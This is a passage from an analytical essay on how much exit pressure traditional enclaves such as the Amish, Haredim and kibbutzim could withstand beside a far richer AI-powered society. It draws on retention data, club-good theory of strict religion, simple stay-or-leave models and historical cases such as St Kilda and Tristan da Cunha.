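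Mazie argued that those who would tolerate such groups underestimate what a meaningful right to leave requires, while those who would reform them underestimate how much the state would have to interfere. He concluded that the chance to leave is a poor test of whether a liberal society should accommodate a group.

Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, tries to avoid the interference by having the state protect basic rights inside a group but leave its schools and property rules alone. The state would focus on helping adults who leave. She argues that they are like immigrants and need similar help with work, housing, health care and education. The philosopher Jeff Spinner-Halev had proposed that Hutterite colonies set aside a few thousand dollars for each person who leaves. Ben-Porath thinks the public should pay, because the colony is already losing a member and the wider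 society is gaining one.

Ben-Porath's proposal suits an AI society, which could easily afford it, but it mostly helps people who have already decided to leave. An exit fund does little for a girl who has never heard of any life but her mother's. Ben-Porath accepts this limit and does not want schools to teach children that they should consider leaving, because that could undermine the community for those who value it.

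### How much retention would survive a fair exit

A fair exit would require enough schooling to live outside, accurate information about life there, money to start with, and a way back for people who change their minds. Amish youth have some of each. They can read, write and do a trade, and those with outside jobs earn wages and know some outsiders. They can also return freely until they are baptised. Hutterites have less, since they own nothing and often have to leave in secret.

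Money probably accounts for little of the high Amish retention rate. The factory workers of Geauga earned enough to support themselves outside the community, and few left. The effect of shunning is harder to assess. Haredi retention is high even though most people who leave stay in touch with their parents, so a community does not need an Amish-style ban to keep most of its young. But some Haredim may have stayed because their parents would have cut them off, and a survey of leavers would miss them.

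Poor information may matter more. Few Amish or Haredi young people have lived among outsiders before they decide whether to stay, and no study shows how many would have decided differently if they had.

Young people who leave would lose something under any policy. Ben-Porath cites the political theorist Jacob Levy's view that a group people could leave without losing anything is not a culture at all. A young man who moves away will miss his mother's cooking and his brothers' jokes even if the whole family wishes him well. Such affection is a fair reason to stay, but a threat to withdraw it is much harder to defend.

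Nobody has measured how many young people would stay if the exit were fair, but birth and retention rates can be used to estimate how many a community could lose before it began to shrink. If a third of the Amish who now stay left instead, retention would fall from 85 to 57 percent. With 6.1 children per wo, each generation would still be about 73 percent larger than the last. The Amish could lose about three in five of those who now stay before their population began to shrink. A new enclave with three children per woman and the same 85 percent retention could lose only about one in five.

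### A funded year outside

An enclave beside an AI society could find out how many of its young people would stay by offering every young adult a year in the AI society before they took any vow. The AI society would pay for a home, living costs, medical care and lessons in whatever they wanted to learn. They could write to their families and visit them. At the end of the year they could come home without having to confess or losing any standing, and they would spend a few months at home before deciding whether to stay.

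If all the young people from one village lived in the same building, they would spend their year away with one another, much as in rumspringa. If only the restless went, going would mark a person as a doubter, and the number who returned would be poor evidence about everyone else. The enclave should therefore treat the year as normal but let people decline it. It would also have to stop teaching that those who die unbaptised go to hell, since few who believed this would risk a year away.

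Suppose the enclave started the scheme in half its villages, chosen by lot, and extended it to the others five years later. In the first few years, 85 percent of young people in the villages still waiting take the vow, as usual, compared with 65 percent in the villages with the scheme. The year outside would then have changed the decision of at least 20 in every 100 young people, who would otherwise have taken the vow and been counted as loyal members.

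This comparison would separate people who prefer the enclave after living elsewhere from people who stay because they don't know the alternative or can't afford to try it. A retention rate counts both groups together. To learn which obstacle to leaving mattered more, the enclave could give some villages the money and the right of return without organising a year away.

The scheme could also increase the number who stay. Under present rules, a homesick young man who has left may feel too proud or too ashamed to go back, and if he has taken the vow, he must repent publicly. A right of return would remove these obstacles. Two of the former Hutterites moved back to Manitoba after more than nine years because they missed their families, but they soon left again, partly because their parents could not accept their new religious work. If the year led more people to return than to leave, the villages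 with the scheme would have the higher retention rate.

Parents in the enclave might object that a year among AIs could bias their daughter's choice. She could fall in love there, come to depend on machines or lose the habits that made village life pleasant. These risks are real, but her eighteen years in the village would have biased her too, and the year would give her some experience of both places. The parents would have a better case if the AI society used the year to recruit her. They could reasonably ask to help choose her hosts and to forbid persuasion.

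A year might also be too short. Levi found the first months outside the hardest, and Anisman says whether former Haredim do well depends on the help they get in the first few years. Some young people would go home out of loneliness just before life outside became easier. On the other hand, the AI society might still feel new after a year, and some who stayed there would regret it later.

A healthy 19-year-old would also have little reason to think about the extra decades of life that the AI society offered. She might gladly return to the enclave at 20 but see that choice differently at 45, when a parent or child fell ill. The exit would remain fair only if the money and the right of return were still available to her then. The enclave also wouldn't know its true retention rate until it had counted the people who left in middle age.

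## Why demanding communities keep members, and what AI wealth would change

Strict Amish groups keep more of their children than lenient ones, which would be surprising if rules were only a burden. Economists of religion have a theory of why strictness might help, and it also suggests what would happen if the outside society became very rich.

### How costly rules can help the people who obey them

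In the early 1970s, liberal Protestant churches in America were shrinking while conservative ones grew. Dean Kelley, a researcher at the National Council of Churches, argued that strict churches were stronger because they gave their members more meaning. According to Christianity Today's *Tell Me Again* (2004), he wanted to call his book *Why Strict Churches Are Strong*, but his publisher insisted on *Why Conservative Churches Are Growing*.

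*Sacrifice and Stigma* (Iannaccone 1992) explains strict religious demands in economic terms. It treats religion as a club good, which members produce together and enjoy more when others take part. A service is better, for example, when everyone joins in the hymns than when only half do. Free riders weaken the group because they enjoy the singing and the neighbours' help but contribute little. A church can't measure enthusiasm, but it can see whether a man wears the plain hat. If the hat is embarrassing enough, people who care little for the group will leave.

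Suppose 60 of a congregation's 100 members each give ten hours a week to its common life, and the other 40 give two. The average is 6.8 hours, and each member gets a benefit equal to the average. The church then bans cars, which reduces each member's benefit by the equivalent of two hours, and the 40 less committed members leave. The average rises to ten, so those who remain get 10 − 2 = 8. They are better off than before, even if cars did no harm. If the ban had reduced their benefit by four hours instead, they would have ended up with 6, which is less than the 6.8 they got when the free riders were still members.

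There is a limit to how much strictness helps. *The Optimal Level of Strictness and Congregational Growth* (Ferguson, 2014) explains that Kelley believed "the stricter the stronger", while Iannaccone expected diminishing returns.

Strict rules also change how committed members spend their time. A teenager without a car or a phone has little to do on a Sunday evening except go to the singing, and the singing is more fun because everyone else is there too.

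This second effect matters more for a community that grows by having children. Driving out half-hearted members may strengthen a church that recruits adults, but in a community like the Amish, every half-hearted child who leaves is a loss. The congregation in the example kept only 60 percent of its members. The strict Andy Weaver Amish of Ohio lost about 3 percent of their children, too few to have made much difference to those who stayed. If the theory explains why this group keeps so many of its children, it is probably because the rules lead young people to spend their time within the group and make that time more rewarding.

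### Haredi charity and Amish visiting

*Subsidized Sacrifice* (Berman 1999) extended the theory to Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews), whose strictness puzzled Berman. When European Jews gained the right to live and work among non-Jews in the nineteenth century, their time became worth more money. Reform Judaism adapted by requiring less of that time, while Haredi leaders required more.

Berman argues that a Haredi community works like an insurance club. Members lend each other money without interest, visit the sick, find spouses for the single and help the unemployed look for work. All this takes time that they could spend earning. Strict dietary rules limit what a man can buy with his wages, so they act like a tax on outside jobs and make him more willing to spend time helping his neighbours. When wages outside rose, some communities made their rules stricter to keep their members' time, and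 people who found the rules too strict left.

Berman also treats long religious study as a signal. A young man who gives up years of earnings to study shows his future in-laws that he is unlikely to abandon their daughter's way of life. In Israel, students could also avoid the army, so a few years of study was weak evidence of commitment. In the 1990s, the average Haredi man there studied until he was 40. Of those aged 41 to 45, 46 percent were still studying full time, although they were already exempt from service for life. In Montreal's Hasidic community, where study brought no military exemption, only 6 percent of men aged 25 or older studied full time.

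Berman concludes that, in the long run, the community must raise the value of what it provides as fast as wages rise outside. That would be hard beside an AI society, whose income might double several times within one lifetime, because neighbours cannot expand help such as sitting with the sick at that rate.

The theory assumes that members gain from each other's company, and a few studies of the Amish have looked at this directly. Stein, Corcoran and colleagues (2020), in *Congregational Cohesion, Retention, and the Consequences of Size Reduction*, used directories to trace family ties within one Old Order congregation over time. The congregation was less cohesive when it was larger, and it kept more members when it was more cohesive. An Amish district typically divides when it reaches 40 households, according to Long and Moore (2014), in *Amish Church District Fissioning and Watershed Boundaries*.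 The smaller size ought to help cohesion, but Stein and colleagues found that a split reduced cohesion if it took away the members who were central to the network.

This result comes from one congregation, and a family that moves to the next district leaves its congregation but remains Amish. The result is therefore better evidence about how congregations hold together than about whether children stay Amish. It does suggest that an enclave should look at who is related to whom before drawing a new boundary.

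The Amish also work at keeping in touch. Stein, Corcoran and Colyer (2019), in *Fostering Interaction in a Strict Non-communal Group*, studied an Amish group that visits members who would otherwise be isolated. A scribe reports the visits in an Amish newspaper, so people who weren't there also hear the news. In Lancaster in 1976, Ericksen and colleagues found that 92 percent of grown Amish children who lived within two miles of their mothers saw them at least once a week.

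### Objections to the strictness theory

Some critics think strict churches grew for reasons other than strictness. Christianity Today's review offers a demographic explanation, and conservative churches would grow faster than liberal ones if their members had more children. Ferguson cites a study by Thomas and Olson in which strictness was still associated with growth after they controlled for fertility. In any case, the objection concerns growth and can't explain why one Amish group keeps a larger share of its children than another.

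Tamney (2005), in *Does Strictness Explain the Appeal of Working-Class Conservative Protestant Congregations?*, objects more directly that the published case studies of congregations do not support the theory. Most of those studies covered middle-class churches, whose members can usually change congregation without losing their families or their trade, so the studies may be weak evidence about the Amish.

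Ferguson's own results are more worrying for an enclave. He used a survey of 1,721 Americans to learn which rules people in different Protestant traditions wanted, and a survey of American congregations to see which ones grew. Liberal Protestants, for example, were no more opposed to alcohol than people with no religion, but they disapproved more of sex before marriage. Only prohibitions that matched the preferences of a church's likely members had any effect on growth. The founders of an enclave would choose rules they believed in. Their grandchildren might see no point in a ban on AI doctors, and then the ban would burden them without giving them like-minded company.

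It is also unclear why most churches are moderate if strictness works so well. The economist Makowsky built a simulation in which low earners give a group more time and high earners give it more money. Strict rules make members contribute more but drive away potential members with money, so moderate groups come to dominate the population.

The theory is therefore plausible for the Amish and the Haredim, but most of the evidence for it comes from adults choosing among churches. The differences between Amish groups also have other possible explanations.

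### A rule for who stays

The choice a young person faces can be written in one line. She stays if

value of life inside ≥ value of the outside option − exit cost.

The value of life inside includes a member's income, work, faith and friends, and the help she can count on. The outside option here means the life she could have if she left with everyone's blessing and with skills as useful as anybody else's. The exit cost is whatever makes her actual move worse than that, such as parents who will not see her or a trade nobody needs. These definitions count the loss of her family only once, as part of the exit cost.

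Researchers can measure some of what people lose by leaving these communities. They can compare incomes and count family visits, and they know that a Hutterite who leaves gets no share of the colony's property. In the Lancaster survey, 34 percent of the grown children who had left the Amish still saw their mothers at least once a week, compared with 41 percent of those who had stayed. Ericksen and colleagues concluded that shunning mattered little in these families. But the survey covered only one settlement, where most leavers joined a similar church. Hutterites or Swartzentruber Amish could lose much more.

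The value members place on faith and belonging is a guess. Inferring it from the fact that they stay would make the rule circular, because the rule is meant to explain why they stay. The rule is still useful for asking what happens when one part of it changes and the others don't.

### A worked example

A person's attachment is the net value to her of staying, counting everything except income and including the exit cost. She stays if her attachment is at least as large as what she would gain from the higher income outside. Both are measured in points, where one point is the value of doubling the enclave's present income.

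How much a large gap in income matters depends on how wellbeing rises with income. One possibility is that each doubling adds the same amount. Another is that wellbeing rises in proportion, so that each extra sum equal to the enclave's income adds a further point:

| Income outside, compared with the enclave | Gain if each doubling adds the same | Gain if wellbeing rises in proportion |
|---|---|---|
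| 2 times | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 9 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 99 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 999 |

If each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of pull, a society 100 times richer attracts people twice as strongly as one ten times richer. If the pull grows in proportion to the gap, it attracts them eleven times as strongly. A woman with an attachment of 8 points to her community would stay even beside a society 100 times richer under the first assumption, but under the second she would leave for one only ten times richer.

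For a whole community, the result also depends on how attachments vary. Suppose they are spread evenly among the young people, either from 0 to 20 points or from 0 to 7. The shares who stay are then:

| Income outside | 0–20 points, equal doublings | 0–20 points, in proportion | 0–7 points, equal doublings | 0–7 points, in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 95% | 95% | 86% | 86% |
| 10 times | 83% | 55% | 53% | 0% |
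| 100 times | 67% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

These spreads are invented, but the table shows two difficulties with forecasting. First, the outcome at a large wealth gap depends on the spread. With equal doublings and the wider spread, an enclave with three children per woman would just about hold its size beside a society 100 times richer. With the narrower spread it would vanish, and so would one with Amish birth rates. Second, present retention rates show how many people are near the point of leaving now, but very little about how firmly the rest are attached. At a twofold gap, the two spreads give similar retention rates of 95 and 86 percent.

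We also can't tell from present communities which curve is right. For example, the income gap between Haredim and other Israeli Jews corresponds to about 0.7 points on both curves.

The assumption that each doubling of income matters equally seems closer to ordinary experience, because an extra thousand dollars a month matters much more to a poor family than to a rich one. But that experience comes from buying more of what is already on sale. An AI society might also sell things that no present income can buy, including extra decades of life, and their value might not follow the same pattern.

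### Did the Amish really resist a widening gap?

Amish retention rose during decades in which America became much richer, but the Amish were getting richer too. Because the rule depends on the gap in wealth between the community and the outside, the rise in retention doesn't show that outside wealth fails to draw the young away.

They did so by selling labour and goods to the outside economy. In Geauga County, Greksa and Korbin found that the share of household heads working in factories, lumber or construction rose from 48 percent in 1973 to 60 percent in 1993. In northern Indiana, many Amish men build recreational vehicles, though they are not allowed to own cars. The industry employs 53 percent of the men in the Elkhart-LaGrange settlement and 56 percent of those in nearby Nappanee, according to figures from Steven Nolt in Archinect's *The Amish Men That Are Building America's RVs*.

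More recently, young people in Holmes County, Ohio, which has a large Amish population, have been catching up. Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* (2024) reports Harvard data on 27-year-olds who grew up there in lower-income homes. Their average household income rose from about $36,000 in 2005 to $45,000 in 2019, after inflation, the largest relative rise of any American county. The figures include non-Amish people and come decades after the big fall in departures in Geauga, but they show that a place shaped by the Amish can more than keep pace with a rich country.

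So the ratio of American to Amish incomes may not have widened at all. If it stayed the same, the Amish record doesn't show what happens when the ratio widens, let alone when it reaches a hundred to one.

The Amish record may offer a little evidence about which of the two curves is right. Suppose an Amish family earned $20,000 and its neighbours $30,000, and both incomes then doubled. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the gain from leaving would not change. If wellbeing rises in proportion to income, the gain would double, and more young people should have left, but fewer did. This favours the first curve, though only weakly, because the Amish also opened their own schools and began to accept factory work in the same period.

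### Income without work

In an AI society, newcomers would receive an income without having to earn it. This would remove an obstacle that former Haredi men face when they leave, since many lack the schooling for skilled work. A man who had never studied algebra could live as well as one with a doctorate, and having no job wouldn't make him unusual.

The change would probably affect the Amish less. Most of the former Amish men Foster interviewed kept their old trades, so the lack of a diploma had not been keeping them in the community. If schooling explains little of Amish retention, making schooling irrelevant should not lower retention much. An enclave that prepared its children only for life inside it, as Haredi schools do with boys, would be at greater risk of losing them.

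A guaranteed income would also compete with the community's insurance. Berman observes that public welfare makes a religious group's help less attractive. An Amish or Haredi family stays partly because others will look after it if the father falls ill. If the AI society promises a home, an income and medical care to anyone who arrives, that family could leave without risking destitution.

Leaving would still be hard in some ways. Former Amish often relied on friends from work to help them settle, and a newcomer without a job would have no colleagues. To help newcomers feel at home, the AI society would have to offer them more than money.

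### If enclave members receive the same payment

The AI society might pay everyone, including people in the enclave. The gap in money income would then close, but a family that refuses AI doctors and household robots couldn't buy much of what makes its neighbours well off. Suppose the payment is 100 times the enclave's present income and the family can find permitted uses for only a tenth of it. The family would live on ten times its present income, a tenth of what its neighbours live on. If each doubling of income counts as one point, the gain from leaving would fall from 6.6 points without the payment to 3.3 with it.

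The money might be best spent on land. Three quarters of the young farm owners in the Lancaster survey got their farms from relatives, and several men told the researchers that a son whose father couldn't help had little chance of starting a farm. A payment to every adult would make young couples less dependent on family help to get a farm, if rich outsiders didn't bid up the price of land.

AI wealth would also make members less dependent on each other. A man who can pay for a new barn doesn't need forty neighbours to raise it, and he may not help when theirs burn down. Berman's model is somewhat reassuring here, because in it wages draw people away from communal work, and this money would take up none of their time. Whether they spent that time on each other would depend on the enclave's customs.

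Israel provides a partial test. In 1995, Haredi families with a father in full-time study earned 18 percent of their income and got at least 70 percent of it from transfers. Most of their children have remained Haredi, so a community can live largely on other people's money and still keep most of its children. But study filled the men's days and gave them standing. An enclave of farmers and carpenters who no longer needed to work would have to find something else that did both.

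Berman warns against paying people only if they belong. If membership brings money, it attracts people who want the money, and the community then demands greater sacrifices to keep them out, which uses up the benefit. Carvalho, in a review of the economics of religious clubs, notes that success can ruin communities that have no way to screen out the free riders it attracts. Paying each person whether or not they belonged would avoid this problem and be fairer to those who left.

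Even an equal payment could change what the enclave's leaders want. In *Development and religious polarization*, Carvalho and Koyama model why Reform Judaism developed in Germany and ultra-Orthodoxy in poorer eastern Europe. In their model, leaders of richer communities did better by relaxing the rules and collecting larger donations, while leaders of poorer ones did better by enforcing the rules and getting more effort from members. Communities in between went through splits and cycles. This suggests that a payment that made every member rich would tempt leaders to loosen the rules. Makowsky's simulation points the other way. Moderate groups did well in it because wages differed, and equal payments would remove much of that difference. Neither model was built for people who live without wages, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

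### If machines undercut what the enclave sells

Without a payment, the enclave would have to earn the money for whatever it needed from outside, and it could lose its customers to automated producers. A settlement in which half the men build motorhomes would be in trouble as soon as robots built them more cheaply. If the outside became ten times richer while the enclave's income halved, the income gap would be twentyfold instead of tenfold. Counting every doubling of the gap equally, this would add one more point to the gain from leaving. The greater danger is that the enclave might be unable to pay its taxes or buy medicine.

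The enclave would also benefit if machine-made cloth, steel and antibiotics cost next to nothing, because it could sell very little and still afford them. Some rich outsiders might pay well for a table because a person made it, as tourists in Amish country do now. A few such customers would be enough to support a small enclave, but perhaps not one whose population doubled every twenty years.

The enclave could also protect its workers by refusing machine-made furniture and buying from its own carpenters. Members would pay more for chairs, but the carpenters would keep jobs that their neighbours respected. Even a member with doubts could then see a use for the rule against machines. But this would bring in no money from outside, and the enclave would still have to pay for whatever it could not make.

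The remaining possibility is to live off the land, but a farming family needs at least ten times as much land as a wage worker's family. At Amish birth and retention rates, the next generation would need about 2.6 times as much as the current one. Smaller families would ease the shortage, but the enclave could then lose far fewer of its children without shrinking.

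## What happened to small communities beside much richer societies

Researchers know so much about the Amish and the Haredim partly because both groups survived. Communities that lost most of their children left few people to interview and no directories from which to count members. Retention rates near 85 percent therefore come from the groups that succeeded, and a typical new enclave should expect to keep a smaller share of its children.

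An invented example shows how large this bias can be. Suppose 100 enclaves start with 200 people each and have three children per woman. Twenty of them keep 85 percent of their children and eighty keep 40 percent, so the average enclave keeps 49 percent. After five generations, each of the twenty has about 670 people and each of the eighty has about 16, if it hasn't already disbanded. A researcher who arrived then would find twenty thriving enclaves and conclude that enclaves keep 85 percent of their children.

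### How long communes last

Many American communes have failed. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) reviews older research, including Stephan and Stephan's study of 143 communes that operated between 1776 and 1900 and Hine's study of 17 in California. For their own study, Bader and colleagues took 550 communes from a 1995 directory, looked for them again in 2000, and established what had happened to 454.

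| Study | What it measured | Secular | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephan and Stephan | Share that lasted 10 years | 17% | 63% |
| Hine | Average lifespan | 10 years | 20 years |
| Bader and colleagues | Share that lasted from 1995 to 2000 | 78% | 86% |

The modern communes appear to last longer partly because of the same bias. A group that formed in 1990 and collapsed in 1993 would not be in the 1995 directory. Of the 454 communes, 85 had disbanded within five years, a rate that would halve their number about every 17 years. If the 96 other communes that Bader and colleagues could not trace had also disbanded, the number would halve about every nine years.

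One explanation for the religious advantage is that members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, while members of a secular one expect a better life now and leave if they don't get it. If so, a secular enclave would be at a disadvantage beside an AI society, because it would have to compete on present comforts. Another explanation is the strictness theory, which *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested by checking whether nineteenth-century American communes that demanded more rituals and sacrifices lasted longer. The results, from 83 communes, supported parts of the theory.

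Bader and colleagues doubt that religion itself makes the difference. When they accounted for each commune's size, age, land ownership and several other features, religion's effect was no longer statistically significant. Communes that owned their land had about 2.5 times the odds of surviving, and each extra year of age raised the odds by 8 percent. Larger communes also did better. The article's coefficient implies that doubling membership raises the odds by about 39 percent, although the article greatly overstates the effect of a 1 percent increase.

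The study's conclusion that religion has no direct effect is too strong. Religious communes had about 77 percent better odds of surviving before the adjustments and about 48 percent better odds afterwards. With only 233 communes in the final analysis, an effect of that size could be real and still not be statistically significant. Religious communes were also older on average, and if they were older because religion had helped them last, adjusting for age removes part of religion's effect.

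These communes averaged only 18 members, so many ended because a few founders lost interest or a landlord sold the land. An enclave could fail for similar reasons in its first ten years, but the communes provide little evidence about whether children stay. Israel's kibbutzim lasted long enough to test that.

### The kibbutzim

A kibbutz is a voluntary community whose members traditionally pooled everything they earned and shared it equally. Young socialist immigrants from eastern Europe founded the first in 1910 and most of the others in the 1930s and 1940s. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky 2007) counts 268 kibbutzim with 120,000 members in 1995. Their living standards had long been above the Israeli average, so most members had little to gain by leaving, but skilled members could gain a lot.

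Kibbutz members did not even own their houses, and those who left lost their share of the farms, factories and swimming pools. Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine that "you can take your brain with you, but you can't take your house". He also said that people born on a kibbutz had less ideological zeal than the founders, so practical considerations mattered more to them.

Abramitzky models the kibbutz as an insurance scheme. People join before they know whether they will be high or low earners, and the difficulty comes when they find out. Suppose half of them could earn H outside and half could earn L, and the common property adds K to what each member can consume. Equal sharing gives everyone (H + L) ÷ 2 + K. High earners stay only if this is at least H, which means

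K ≥ (H − L) ÷ 2.

If high earners could make 140 outside and low earners 60, a kibbutz that pays everyone equally can keep its high earners only if the common property is worth at least 40 to each member. If outside pay for high earners rises to 200, the property must be worth at least 70. If it is worth less, the kibbutz must either lose its high earners or pay them more than everyone else. This is the stay-or-leave rule from the previous section, where the exit cost is the property a member gives up by leaving.

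Events in the 1980s and 1990s made the condition harder to meet. The kibbutzim had borrowed heavily, partly to enlarge homes so that children could move out of separate quarters and live with their parents. High inflation kept the loans cheap until 1985, when the government linked them to prices and raised interest rates, leaving many kibbutzim with huge debts. In the mid-1990s, a technology boom raised what skilled members could earn in the cities.

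More than 20 percent of kibbutz members left between 1983 and 1995, or about 2 percent a year. Those who left were mostly between 20 and 40 and tended to be more educated and skilled than those who stayed. People moved to the city from other rural parts of Israel at a higher rate. Still, the kibbutz population, which had grown for decades, began to shrink.

The debt crisis also showed how much common wealth mattered. How badly a kibbutz suffered depended largely on luck, such as the timing of its loans, and new regulations stopped kibbutzim from covering one another's debts. Abramitzky later compared 184 kibbutzim and found that, for a typical one, being richer by one standard deviation raised the chance of keeping full equal sharing from 14 to 26 percent. It also lowered the chance of choosing the least equal system from 57 to 36 percent. While every kibbutz still shared equally, the wealthier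 ones had lost fewer members.

Abramitzky found that socialist ideology also helped preserve equal sharing, though less than wealth did, and was not an important influence on departures. He measured ideology by votes for socialist parties and membership of the more socialist kibbutz movement. These are rough measures of belief, so the study may understate ideology's importance.

The kibbutzim survived, but most gave up the rule that had set them apart, equal sharing of all income. By 2004, only about 15 percent still followed it. Most of the others let members keep part of their earnings and pooled the rest as a safety net.

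A kibbutz mainly risked losing its skilled members, because the others could earn little outside. If an AI society paid every newcomer the same income, the least skilled member would have as much to gain by leaving as the most skilled. Common property would then have to make up the whole difference between the average income inside and the income outside.

### Amana's vote to end communal life

The Amana Colonies, a religious community in Iowa, gave up communal life in a single vote. The community had moved there between 1855 and 1864 and built seven villages, where members worked at assigned jobs and ate in communal kitchens. They sold calico and woollens to outsiders. *Communal Life in Amana* notes that individuals had the right to leave.

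In 1932, Amana's members voted to turn the community into a joint-stock corporation and received shares in it. The Historical Marker Project's *Amana History* gives three causes: the Great Depression, the inefficiency of the communal system and the dissatisfaction of the young. These are hard to separate, because a failing economy gives young people more to be dissatisfied about. Dissatisfied young people helped persuade the community to change its rules for everyone, and they did not have to leave to do so.

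The change was hard on families that had relied on the community for everything. In Iowa PBS's *Change in the Amana Society*, a resident recalled that most people had never handled money and did not know what a budget was. They now had to find jobs, pay taxes and buy their own stoves.

The church continued as a separate organisation. If researchers had measured retention by church membership, they might have seen no break in 1932, when the communal way of life ended. An enclave should therefore decide in advance what it is trying to preserve. A similar vote might be a success for an enclave that cares most about its faith, but it would end the way of life of one that cares most about living without AI.

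### St Kilda and Tristan da Cunha

The last residents of St Kilda, a group of islands off the west coast of Scotland, asked the government to take them away. People had been leaving for generations, but the population did not fall steadily. In 1852, 36 islanders left for Australia, reducing the population to about 70 (National Trust for Scotland, *St Kilda*). It was still 74 in 1911 and 71 in 1921. It then fell to 43 by 1927 (National Records of Scotland, *Stories from St Kilda*) and to 36 by 1930.

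After losing a third of its people, the community held its size for nearly seventy years, then halved in nine years. The First World War seems to have been the turning point. A naval detachment brought regular mail and food, and when it left, the islanders felt more isolated than before. More able-bodied young people emigrated, and the island's economy broke down. Family Tree's *Last inhabitants of St Kilda evacuated* adds that influenza killed four men in 1926 and that crops failed repeatedly during the decade.

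In a petition of 10 May 1930, now in the National Records of Scotland, the islanders asked for homes and work on the mainland. They wrote that the island had been losing manpower for years and that several of the remaining men had decided to leave that year. Anyone who wanted to stay would have had to manage without them. Many of the other islanders were older or widowed, and parents saw little future there for their children. Everyone left on 29 August 1930.

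The people of Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, made the opposite choice. A volcanic eruption in October 1961 forced out all 264 of them (the figure given in History Today's *The Evacuation of Tristan da Cunha*), and they were soon living in England. At home they had lived on fish and potatoes, spun wool by the light of oil lamps and travelled in bullock carts. Time magazine described the journey as moving them nearly a hundred years forward.

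In England the islanders received permanent homes near Southampton, and many found jobs. But they also caught chest infections and grew homesick, as Peaceful Societies recounts. The British government tried to keep them in England. Peter Munch's *Culture and Superculture in a Displaced Community* (1964) describes how the islanders, who had a long tradition of equality and no government, united for the first time to demand their return. In December 1962, a member of Parliament said that practically all of them wanted to go back (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 December 1962 vol 669 c27W*).

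They voted overwhelmingly to return, and around 200 went home, according to Oregon State University's *Most Remote Inhabited Volcanic Island*. The website British Empire also gives a figure of some 200, but only for those who returned in November 1963, after an advance party had gone in April. The government had planned to send about 50 people in that party. If it did, roughly 250 people returned, or about 95 percent of those who had left. If the total was 200, the share was about 76 percent. Four of the women who returned in November had married Englishmen while they were away.

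The islanders lived in a much richer society for about two years, with housing and work, and most of them still preferred home. Their stay is the closest real case to the funded year that an enclave might offer its young people to live outside. Their choice is good evidence that people who have tried modern comforts can turn them down.

The islanders' 1962 vote is weaker evidence about an AI society. Living in England made the islanders ill, whereas an AI society might cure them. The voters also included parents and grandparents, who had built more of their lives on the island than an 18-year-old would have. The vote shows what people wanted in 1962, but not what their children would want later.

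The two cases also differ in whether leaving separated people from their family and friends. The people of Tristan left together and could return together, so going home did not mean losing their neighbours. On St Kilda, people left a few at a time. By 1930, a young man who stayed would have lost most of his companions, so the ties that had once kept people on the island now gave them a reason to leave. The same could happen in an enclave. If most of a young woman's friends and two of her sisters had already moved to the AI society, she might have to follow them to stay close.

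Tristan also had enough people to run the settlement, and its crawfish cannery, which the eruption had destroyed, could be rebuilt. St Kilda had 36 people, with too few able-bodied men to do the work.

### Bhutan's emigration to Australia

Bhutan is a country rather than an enclave, but it kept out television until 1999, and many of its young people are now leaving for Australia. Australia's output per person is more than ten times Bhutan's at market exchange rates, though lower prices in Bhutan narrow the gap in living standards.

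About 66,000 Bhutanese live abroad, compared with a population of just over 765,000, according to Gyelmo's *Outmigration from Bhutan Reaches Critical Levels* (2025). Gyelmo writes that a significant majority of them are in Australia, but Kuensel's *Outmigration* (2025) puts the number there at just over 25,000 in 2024, which would be less than two fifths of the total. That was about twice the 12,000 who lived there in 2020.

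Kuensel also reports that departures through Bhutan's international airport rose from fewer than 500 a month before the pandemic to more than 5,000 by early 2023. Most of these travellers cannot have moved to Australia for good, since the Bhutanese population there grew by only about 13,000 in four years. Visas are a better guide to how many people are leaving for Australia. The Bhutanese (2026) reports that Bhutanese citizens received 9,084 Australian visas between July 2025 and April 2026, of which 5,142 went to people already in Australia. The other 3,942 equal about 0.5 percent of Bhutan's population.

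Most of those leaving are young, so the rate among young adults is higher. If young adults make up a quarter of the population and nearly all new migrants, about 2.5 percent of them leave each year, before counting returns. The kibbutzim lost members at a similar rate. Australia also decides whom to admit, whereas an AI society with an open border would take everyone who came.

Few of these migrants seem to be rejecting Bhutanese life. The Star's *Bhutan's emigration dilemma* (2025) reports a World Bank survey in which 63.5 percent of those already abroad said they would consider returning if jobs and working conditions improved. But saying this doesn't commit them to returning, and The Bhutanese finds that more people are renewing their visas instead of going home. They are also taking more young children with them, who will grow up as Australians.

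More than 110,000 people left Bhutan's rural communities between 2005 and 2017 (National Statistics Bureau, 2026), well before the rush to Australia. A young person may love her country, intend to return and still raise her children elsewhere. Bhutan can try to bring migrants back by creating better jobs, but an enclave that refused AI could never match what the AI society offered.

### Comparing the cases

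| Community | Income gap | Ease of leaving | Shared belief | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kibbutzim | None on average, large for skilled members | Free to go, but without a share of the property | Socialism, weaker among those born there | Villages survived, most gave up equal sharing |
| Amana | No good figure | Free to go | A common religion | Church continued, communal life ended in 1932 |
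| St Kilda | Large, no good figure | Remote, but with government help in 1930 | A common way of life | Everyone left in 1930 |
| Tristan da Cunha | Large, no good figure | Already in England, with homes | Equality and attachment to the island | Most returned in 1963 |
| Bhutan | More than tenfold at market exchange rates | Needs a visa | A national culture | About 9 percent live abroad |

The income gap does not predict these outcomes well. The people of Tristan went home despite a very large gap, while most kibbutzim changed their central rule even though their average member was not poor. Shared belief does not predict them well either, since Amana's members kept their religion and still voted to end communal life.

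The best predictor is whether people expected to make a decent living at home. The kibbutzim that stayed rich were more likely to keep equal sharing, and the people of Tristan had a fishing industry they could rebuild. Amana was in economic trouble when it voted, St Kilda could no longer support itself, and Bhutanese migrants say better jobs might bring them home. But people leaving can also damage the economy. St Kilda's economy failed partly because young men had left, and its failure drove more of them to leave. The kibbutz evidence is stronger because luck played a large part in which ones fell into debt.

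A larger population seems to protect a community from sudden collapse. Larger communes lasted longer, and Tristan had seven times as many people as St Kilda had at the end. But size did not stop Amana or the kibbutzim from changing their rules.

The effects of belief and prosperity are harder to separate. Many of the 16 religious kibbutzim kept equal sharing, but they had also escaped the debt crisis. Either their faith or their finances could explain why they kept it, so their example doesn't show whether faith can preserve a demanding way of life when the money runs out.

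## What a large gap in health and lifespan would do

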